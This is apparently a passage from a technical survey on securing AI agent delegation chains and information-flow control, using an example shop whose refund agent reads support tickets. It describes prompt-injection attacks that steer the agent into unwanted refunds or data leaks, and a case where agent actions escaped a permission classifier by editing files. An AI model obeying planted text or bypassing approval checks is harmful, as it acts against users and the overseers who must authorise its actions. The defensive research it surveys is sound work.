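A service that holds Mara's token can often misuse it directly, so the false history may be the main additional harm. RFC 8693 doesn't let services base access decisions on earlier actors, but companies may still use the history in audits or to enforce a rule that a person must have been involved. The optional `may_act` claim restricts who may act for a subject by identity, but doesn't require the actor's token to belong to the same job. In a reply on the list, Ayesha asked whether a server would need to check both this claim and each token's intended recipient, or only one.

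Several drafts from June 2026 propose stronger records of delegation. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate claim for the delegation chain, on the grounds that `act` omits the limits set at each hop and that the server writes it without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether a recipient can verify it or has only the actors' declarations. The transaction-token draft leaves less room for splicing, because a replacement token must keep the original `txn` and `sub`.

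### Tokens that can only become narrower

A chain also needs attenuation, the rule that a principal may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, build this rule into the signature. The issuer has a secret key k and computes

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier).

Anyone who holds the token can add a condition cᵢ by computing

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).

The holder passes on all the conditions but only the latest signature. The next holder can add more conditions but can't remove any, because that would require an earlier signature, which they can't work out from a later one. The issuer uses k to recompute the series and check the latest signature.

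Ben could have a macaroon for northern refunds of up to $100. Before his agent reads a ticket about order 7650, the application could add the conditions "order 7650 only" and "at most $95". If text planted in the ticket then led the agent to request a refund on another order, the request would fail. The application has to take the order number from a reliable record, such as the customer's purchase history, before the model reads the ticket. If the model chooses the order after reading the ticket, the condition may name an order the attacker picked.

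*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a current system in this tradition for agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol. When the model proposes a call, a policy engine outside the model checks, among other things, whether the stated purpose is on an approved list, whether the agent has obtained the prerequisite permissions, and whether sensitive arguments came from a trusted source. If the call passes, the engine signs a token for that action, and a gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. In the example policy for bank payments, the token covers one call and lasts 30 seconds.

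An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d,

where a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. The values for the new token have a prime. Since d must fall each time, no chain can continue forever. But r has to stay the same, so an agent with a token for all northern orders can't use these rules to pass on authority for just one. The policy engine must make the first token specific.

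Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacked tasks. The attack success rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. On tasks without attacks, completion fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, and no attacker adapted to the defence. The figures combine all of AgentCap's checks, so they don't show how much attenuation contributed. In a small separate test that bears more directly on attenuation, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

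None of the published checks limits how many tokens an agent may request. If planted text led Ben's agent to request 60 refunds, and each one looked legitimate by itself, AgentCap would probably issue 60 tokens.

### A shared key and a claim for EUR 9,000

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested a delegation chain in Agent2Agent, a protocol through which independently built agents send each other tasks. The chain's checks did not enforce attenuation. In the experiment, a reimbursement client started the workflow, a patient agent set out what it authorised, a hospital agent validated the claim, and an insurance agent decided it.

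At each hop, the sender signed its request and a description of itself. A separate record contained the original authorisation, including the maximum amount and the expected path. Donno and colleagues tried 15 attacks, including impersonation, altered amounts, repeated requests and expired records, and the system rejected 14. In the remaining attack, they expanded the authority that the patient agent passed to the hospital so that it included permission to approve reimbursements. The path checker accepted this because it compared the parties and their order but not their permissions. They ran this test on the path checker alone, so it doesn't show that an outsider could defeat the whole system.

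A separate experiment assumed a dishonest hospital. All the components that created or verified authorisation records shared one HMAC key, so the hospital agent had it too. The agent raised the maximum amount from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, recomputed the HMAC and signed the new request with its own key. Every check passed. The HMAC proved only that someone with the shared key had made the record.

Transaction tokens avoid this problem if the token service signs with a private key and the other services have only the public key, as in the draft's example. Macaroons need more care, because any service that holds k to check tokens can also forge them.

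Excluding network time, the full set of checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, compared with 0.02 for the basic workflow, and increased the data sent from 513 to 3,870 bytes. Donno and colleagues used synthetic health data and a path fixed in advance, and the agents lost their record of accepted requests whenever they restarted. They did not test simultaneous duplicate requests, which a queue can produce. They ran five of the attacks 100 times each, and the system rejected all 500 attempts. The checks gave the same result every time, so the repetitions reveal little about other attacks.

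### Withdrawing authority after a number of uses

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) tests the method Tallam favours, in which a credential expires after n uses instead of after a set time. If the shop withdraws its permission after the agent has made k calls, the agent can make at most n − k more. With a time limit of T, an agent making calls at rate v could make up to v × T more. Even notifying every service immediately allows v × Δ calls, where Δ is the network delay.

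Parakhin simulated four methods in three situations, with ten runs of each. The table gives the average number of unauthorised calls:

| Method | Fast sales agent | Payment agents in a delegation chain | Agents with a sudden burst of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify every service immediately | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Check at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Expire after a set time | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
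| Expire after a set number of uses | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The use limit did best by far for the fast agent, but the size of the advantage follows from the settings, which had the agent making 100 calls per time step for 60 steps against a limit of 50 uses. In the burst scenario, the time limit was 3,000 steps and the simulation ended after 300, so no credential could expire. With the slower payment agents, the use limit did slightly worse than the time limit, and immediate notification did best.

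An attacker can still do harm within a limit on calls. Fifty refunds at $95 come to $4,750, and Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could save the remaining calls for the most damaging actions. Reducing n to ten would cut the possible loss to $950, but one call in ten would then need a fresh check, instead of one in 50. The credential also needs a time limit, because an agent making one call a day could keep a 50-use credential for 50 days. Neither limit withdraws refunds already in the queue, so the function also has to check for revocation.

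### Who appears in the audit log

In the original chain, the function's log shows only the function's role, so an investigator can't trace the refund on order 7731 to Ben. Surapani and colleagues call this an attribution gap, where the caller's credential is valid but nobody can connect the call to a task that a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

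With transaction tokens, every component inside the shop can log the same `txn` and `sub`, and the agent extension lets them log the agent too. An investigator can then find every step by searching for one `txn`. The signature ties the identifier to the requester, so the returns desk's program can no longer attribute its own refund to Mara just by supplying her name. AgentCap also includes the log entry number of the authorisation decision in the token, so an investigator can trace each call to the reason it was allowed.

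Engineers must not log complete tokens, because someone who read the log could replay them. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow engineers to log a hash of the token, or its contents without the signature, if the company takes care with personal data such as IP addresses. Signed tokens also don't protect the log. An attacker who controls a service may be able to delete its entries, so Surapani and colleagues recommend storage that only accepts additions, with each entry linked to the previous one by a hash.

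### What the reviews find missing

Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of mechanisms with seven requirements, drawing on 89 sources. The least satisfied requirement is a limit on the combined effect of a series of permitted actions. Tools that track information or record its history partly meet it, but none of the mechanisms reviewed enforces a cumulative limit based on the original task. A transaction token for each of Ben's 60 refunds would not enforce such a limit either.

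Tracing the requester, withdrawing authority and keeping reliable logs work fairly well within one organisation but break down between organisations. Explicit delegation and attenuation have suitable token formats but no shared vocabulary, so a payment provider can't tell whether the shop's `refund.create` is narrower than one of its own scopes. Several research systems check each call before it runs, but no standard requires this everywhere. Two of the review's authors made the ratings, and a rating of "none" means they found no such mechanism in their sources, not that none exists.

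Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compare nine existing standards against eight requirements and reach a similar conclusion. No standard meets all eight, and none fully provides tamper-evident logs or revocation that travels promptly down the chain. The nine standards don't include transaction tokens. The paper also examines the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and finds that none meets any of the eight requirements by default, so developers have to add these protections themselves.

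Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that issues a narrower token at each delegation. Only the broker holds the signing secret, so an intermediary like the dishonest hospital can't rewrite its own authority. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 out of 8,100 actions, compared with all 8,100 under one broad credential. The size of this difference depends mainly on how small the simulated tasks were, as Dantuluri and Sundi partly acknowledge. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

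### A genuine token for a refund Ben never wanted

Suppose planted text in a ticket leads Ben's agent to request a $95 refund on northern order 7650. The token service issues a transaction token for Ben, order 7650 and the northern region, and the function pays the refund because everything matches. Every signature is genuine, and someone reading the audit log would reasonably conclude that Ben chose the refund.

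Surapani and colleagues distinguish between proving that the holder of a key signed something and proving that a person intended the result. Ordinary signatures reliably prove the first, but proving intent is an open problem because the model's reasoning comes between the person's instruction and the final call and leaves no cryptographic record. Adding signatures further down the chain would only confirm the order number that reached the gateway.

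They see two ways to close this gap: involve a person in consequential actions, or prove formally that an action falls within the original instruction. A formal proof would need a precise statement of what Ben meant by a sentence in ordinary English. Asking him is much more practical for a refund, because he can check an order number and an amount in a few seconds.

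## Tracking where data came from and approving the result

A check on where the order number came from could stop the unwanted refund on order 7650, which checks on Ben's rights can't do. The agent's application has this information when it fetches the ticket, but the information is lost once the model has turned the ticket into an ordinary API call.

Information-flow control is a set of techniques for tracking where data came from. Software attaches a provenance label to each piece of data to record its origin, updates the labels when programs combine data, and checks them before any action with serious consequences.

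### Labels and how they combine

The simplest scheme has two labels for trust (trusted and untrusted) and two for secrecy (public and secret). Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to AI agents in a system called FIDES. A result is as untrusted as its least trusted input and as secret as its most secret one. If ⊔ means "the more restrictive of the two labels", a program that computes f(x, y) gives the result the label

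label(f(x, y)) = label(x) ⊔ label(y).

Labels can also name the people who may read the data. If Ben and Mara may read one file, and Mara and an auditor may read another, only Mara may read a summary of both.

The same rule covers a language model. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input shaped its answer, so everything the model produces after reading an untrusted ticket is untrusted too. Before a consequential tool call, the software can then make two checks:

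1. The choice of tool and all its arguments come from trusted data.
2. Everyone who will receive the data is among its permitted readers.

The second check would have stopped the ServiceNow attack, in which an administrator's agents copied a forbidden ticket into the attacker's own ticket. The attacker could read the destination but was not permitted to read the source, and the administrator's wide rights do not affect this check.

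Here is how the first check would treat the refund on order 7650:

1. Ben asks the agent to deal with the morning's tickets. His request is trusted.
2. The application fetches a ticket and labels its text untrusted.
3. The model looks up order 7650, which the policy allows because a lookup is harmless. The record belongs to the shop, but the result is still untrusted, because an untrusted number selected it. Even the price of $95 is now untrusted.
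4. The model requests the refund. The order number and the amount are both untrusted, so the policy refuses.

This stops the attack, but an honest customer with a broken kettle gets the same refusal, because their order number also came from a ticket. The rule as it stands prevents the agent from doing its job.

FIDES reduces the problem by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the model needs a fact from the text, it can send the variable to a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. FIDES makes the format part of the label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text.

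In the shop, ordinary code could list the three orders on the account that opened the ticket, and the second model could pick one. Planted text might change which order the model picks, but could not add another customer's order to the list. The shop could reasonably trust the choice enough to issue a refund.

If a $95 refund depends on a yes-or-no answer to "did the kettle arrive broken?", a customer can still get it by lying, without any prompt injection. Labels can keep text in the ticket from changing which action the agent takes, but somebody still has to judge whether the claim is true.

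### Labels in serverless functions

*Secure Serverless Computing Using Dynamic Information Flow Control* (Alpernas, Flanagan and colleagues, 2018) describes Trapeze, a system that carried labels through chains of serverless functions well before companies gave agents access to such chains. Trapeze puts each function in a sandbox and passes its inputs and outputs through a small trusted program. When a logged-in user's request starts a function, the function gets that user's label. Any function it calls and any record it writes inherit the label. A function can read only records whose labels are at or below its own, and the data store behaves as if the others did not exist.

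This is one way to avoid the problem of the shop with a million customers, where one function's role has to cover everybody's orders. Under Trapeze, each run of the function could read only the records that the current customer's label allows, even though the role permits access to far more.

Alpernas and colleagues also found a serious leak in an older design, which raised a function's label whenever the function read something secret. Suppose Eve has taken control of a function and wants a 64-bit secret belonging to Bob. Her function starts 64 helpers, one for each bit, then reads the secret and stores a marker for each bit that is 1. Each helper looks for its own marker and then tries to send Eve a message. A helper that finds its marker has read data derived from Bob's secret, so its label rises and the system blocks its message. Eve receives messages only from the helpers whose bit is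 0, so she can work out that the other bits are 1.

Security researchers often ignored this leak because a single program reveals only about one bit by stopping. But a serverless platform can run many copies at once, and the attack extracted 170 bits a second on AWS. Trapeze closes the leak by fixing a function's label before the function reads anything. The function can request a higher label, but only before it reads the data that label reveals, and it can't lower the label again.

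Some information has to flow the other way. A customer needs to know whether a card company approved a payment, although the answer depends on card details that the shop's owner may not see. Trapeze permits this through declassifiers, small trusted functions that release particular results. Alpernas and colleagues tried the system on three existing applications:

| Application | Lines changed for Trapeze | Lines of trusted declassifiers | Change in running time |
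|---|---|---|---|
| Hello, Retail!, an online shop with 21 functions | 3 | 104 | +52% and +92% in two workloads |
| gg, a system for building software | 2 | 94 | −4% to +8% |
| An image-analysis service | 0 | 0 | +10% and +12% |

Most of the delay in the shop came from starting the sandbox, which added about 100 milliseconds to each call. The counts of changed lines are small, but they exclude the work of moving the applications to Trapeze's own data store. Alpernas and colleagues also replaced some functions with malicious ones that tried to leak data, and Trapeze blocked them.

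Trapeze protects only secrecy, so it would not stop the refund on order 7650. But it shows that labels can follow data through functions, event streams and stored records without rewriting the application. The newer systems for agents are mostly not designed to do this.

### Labels in the agent's runtime

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark that the AgentCap study also used. Against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, 152 planted instructions succeeded. With FIDES's label checks, AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes. Costa and colleagues inspected these and concluded that none should count, because the policy had blocked the action or deliberately allowed it, or the attack had only altered some text. An attacker can therefore still corrupt a summary, even if they can't redirect the agent.

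The protection costs a good deal of useful work. This table gives the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

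Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but both agents in that comparison have checks (the last two columns). The simple average across the four areas falls from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES.

Some of this loss comes from the model. GPT-4o confused variable names and made needless calls, and replacing it with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed from 41% to 68%. Both models are old, so a current one would probably lose fewer tasks to such mistakes. But a better model would not recover the tasks that the policy refuses by design. For example, many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks exist to prevent.

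Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. A company would lack this advantage, because its engineers have to guess which fields an attacker can reach.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a less detailed approach that needs less preparation. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, meaning central rules that users and programs can't override. An administrator gives fixed labels to each agent, tool and document database, rather than to individual pieces of data. SEAgent records how information moves between them and checks the path against its rules, which can allow an action, block it or prompt the user. In the shop, a rule could require Ben's approval whenever a path leads from the ticket reader to the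 refund tool.

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation in SEAgent as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. SEAgent can't fully enforce this definition because, as they acknowledge, it often can't know the minimum in advance, so it uses its labels and rules as a substitute.

Ji and colleagues report that no attack on SEAgent succeeded in their tests, which included planted instructions, poisoned document databases and untrusted agents. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. This is a much better result than FIDES achieved, but the comparison doesn't show which design is better, because the two teams used different policies and measured usefulness on different benchmarks. SEAgent's threat model also assumes that the tools come from a trusted supplier.

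### Checking the whole history of an action

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, describe PCAS, which keeps more of the history. It records every message, tool call and result in a graph and links each event to the earlier ones that influenced it. Before an action runs, a monitor outside the model gathers everything the action depends on, including events from other agents, and applies the company's rules. Adapted to the shop, three of these rules might be:

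```
Untrusted(e) :- ReadsTicket(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, earlier), Untrusted(earlier).
Denied(a)    :- IsRefund(a), DependsOn(a, e), Untrusted(e).
```

The second rule applies to its own results, so it follows the chain back through any number of steps. If one agent reads a ticket, a second summarises it and a third requests a refund, the monitor still connects the refund to the ticket. A plain list of calls would show only that the read came before the refund request.

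PCAS is best known for raising policy compliance from 48% to 93%. It was tested on six customer-service tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 90 runs with PCAS and 90 without. In the runs without PCAS, the prompt contained the company's policy in plain English. In the others, the PCAS monitor enforced formal rules and explained each refusal to the agent, which could then try something else. In one task, a customer who had booked a flight by accident kept rewording the reason for cancelling to get a cancellation that the policy didn't cover. The agents passed this task in one of 15 runs without PCAS and in every run with it.

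The 48% and 93% are the rates at which agents completed the task correctly without PCAS (43 of 90 runs) and with it (84 of 90). No run with PCAS broke the formal rules, and the six failures were mistakes such as choosing the wrong payment method. Palumbo and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the model's reasoning. However, GPT-5.2 passed the booking task in four of five runs without PCAS and only two of five with it, though this difference may be chance because there were so few runs.

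The researchers also chose the six tasks to provoke particular violations, and wrote rules for them. The result is strong evidence that a monitor enforces a rule better than a prompt does, but weak evidence about how much an ordinary company would gain, since many of its requests would not provoke a violation.

In a separate test of planted instructions, GPT-4.1-mini sent secret merger plans to an attacker in all five runs when only its prompt forbade this, and in none when PCAS enforced any of three policy settings. The agent still completed its legitimate task, sending an internal email, every time. The test used a single attack on a small model, so the perfect score doesn't show how much work a broad policy would block.

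PCAS would also struggle with the 60 refunds of $95. Its rule language has no built-in way to express limits such as three refunds per customer per day, and Palumbo and colleagues warn that adding them by hand is error-prone.

### Whether labels survive the queue

When Ben's agent calls the refund API, its runtime may hold a complete record of how the ticket influenced the call, but the message on the queue contains none of it. The four systems differ in how far their labels reach:

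| System | Where it keeps labels | Coverage of later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trapeze | On each run of a function and each stored record | Labels pass through supported event streams and stay with records; data leaves only through channels whose labels permit it |
| FIDES | On messages, tool results and variables | In the tests, the software assigned labels afresh whenever a tool read data |
| SEAgent | On agents, tools and document databases | It monitors agents' dealings with tools, which does not cover a queue behind a tool |
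| PCAS | In a graph of messages, calls and results | It covers only components that report to the graph; an agent that runs code can bypass it through files or network connections |

Only Trapeze has been shown to carry labels through the later parts of a chain like Ben's, and its labels concern secrecy. The formal model behind FIDES labels whatever a tool writes to storage, but a company would have to build that into its own database. *ActPlane* (2026) moves label tracking into the operating system and aims to cover an agent's indirect actions as well as its direct ones. That could help with the files that PCAS misses, but labels could follow a refund to a queue on another company's computers only if the queue supported them.

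To carry a trust label from the ticket to the payout, the shop would have to change almost every step:

1. The agent's application attaches the label to the API call. The model can't do this itself, because planted text could persuade it to call the order number trusted.
2. A trusted service signs the label together with the order number and amount, perhaps inside the transaction token, so that no later program can remove it.
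3. The refund service and the function pass the label on, and apply the combining rule if they merge the refund with other data.
4. The database stores the label beside the refund, and the trigger copies it to the payout row.
5. The webhook sender checks the label before it signs. If a row has no label, the sender treats the row as untrusted.

Without the last rule, an attacker could gain trust by using an old program that doesn't produce labels. The rule also requires the shop to update all its legitimate programs before turning on the check.

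Stored labels would also help with second-order injection. A customer's delivery name would still be marked untrusted when a reporting program read it a month later. But customers supply much of what a shop stores, so if each row had a single label, nearly every row would soon be marked untrusted. Labelling individual fields avoids some of this but requires more bookkeeping.

A label is of little use once it leaves the company. The shop could send the word "untrusted" to the payment provider in a webhook, but the two have no agreed meaning for it, and the provider can't check how the shop assigned it. The shop therefore has to make its decision before it sends the webhook.

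### Where to ask for approval

When a label check finds an untrusted refund, the software can ask a person instead of refusing. The simplest place to ask is before the agent's first call. Ben would be the right person to ask, since he knows what he wanted the agent to do. He would see a request to refund $95 on order 7650, and might remember that he only asked for a summary of the tickets.

Ben sees the call's arguments at this point, but not what the later steps will do with them. If the payout uses bank details from the customer's profile, he can't see that somebody changed them an hour ago. On southern order 7731, a prompt without the region would show him the same order number he had already misread, and he would probably approve it. In the thumbnail attack, a prompt to approve a photo upload wouldn't show that a function would later run part of the file's name as a command.

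The shop could instead ask a reviewer for approval just before the last irreversible step, when the webhook sender is about to sign. By then the payee, amount and region are fixed, and the reviewer can also see whether anyone has already refunded the order. This check covers payouts that reached the table by other routes, such as the returns desk's faulty program.

The drawback is that Ben has moved on to other tickets. Whoever reviews the payout needs the original ticket and the requester's name, which the shop's chain didn't carry. The approval also has to cover one exact payout and lapse if any detail changes, like the single-use permits Santos-Grueiro proposes. Any other irreversible effect of the chain, such as an email to the customer, needs its own check.

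A preview shows Ben some of the later information before he approves the refund. The shop's database could add the refund row inside a transaction, let the trigger create the payout, read the result and then undo everything. Ben would see the region, the payee and any error from the trigger. Ordinary code should write this preview from the database, because an agent that has followed planted text may also describe the refund misleadingly.

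A trial run works only for effects the database can undo, so it can't include the payment provider unless the provider offers trial runs of its own. The preview can also go out of date while the real request waits on the queue, so the webhook sender should compare the final payout with the version Ben approved and stop if they differ.

The shop could avoid interrupting Ben at all by holding each payout for an hour, during which he or Mara could cancel it from a list. Sixty refunds in a morning would stand out on that list, even if each looked normal in a separate prompt. Honest customers would hardly notice the wait.

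But the delay only helps if someone looks at the list, so it works best with an alarm for unusual totals. It also has to come before the irreversible step. Once the money leaves, the shop depends on the provider or the customer to return it, and nobody can take back a secret that an attacker has read.

### How carefully people review

An approval means little if the reviewer grants it without checking the request. One of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, on a system that looks up drug-safety data, is an extreme example. A simulated supervisor refused the agent's first request for access and approved a repeat, and the error message told the agent to keep asking until it got permission. Every run then met the policy because an approval preceded each lookup, but that doesn't show whether the access was a good idea.

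The evidence about real people in this literature is mostly warnings. Costa and colleagues write that approval prompts can lead to "confirmation fatigue" and leave people open to manipulation, but they don't measure either effect. Surapani and colleagues also warn about tired approvers.

Tallam cites a delegation system by Chen that let agents carry out 79.5% of actions on their own, blocked 14.4% and referred 6.1% to a person. At that rate, an agent that attempts 500 actions a day would have about 30 referred to a person. These percentages don't measure how often the person would judge those actions correctly.

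The available evidence for replacing the person with an automated reviewer is not encouraging. In the deliberately ambiguous test of Claude Code's permission system described earlier, 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent carried them out by editing files. A human reviewer would miss refunds in the same way if the approval prompt appeared only for the refund tool and the agent could add a refund row some other way.

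The shop could check how well its reviewers catch faults by mixing a few harmless test refunds with known faults into the list and counting how many Ben stops. If he catches most of them when he sees five prompts a day but few when he sees fifty, the shop has good reason to ask for approval less often.

Labels alone won't reduce the number of prompts much, because nearly every refund in a support inbox begins with an untrusted ticket. The shop could first use ordinary code to check that the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket and that the refund will go to the original card. Small refunds that pass could go through after the hour's delay without a prompt, so Ben would have more time to read the ones that fail.
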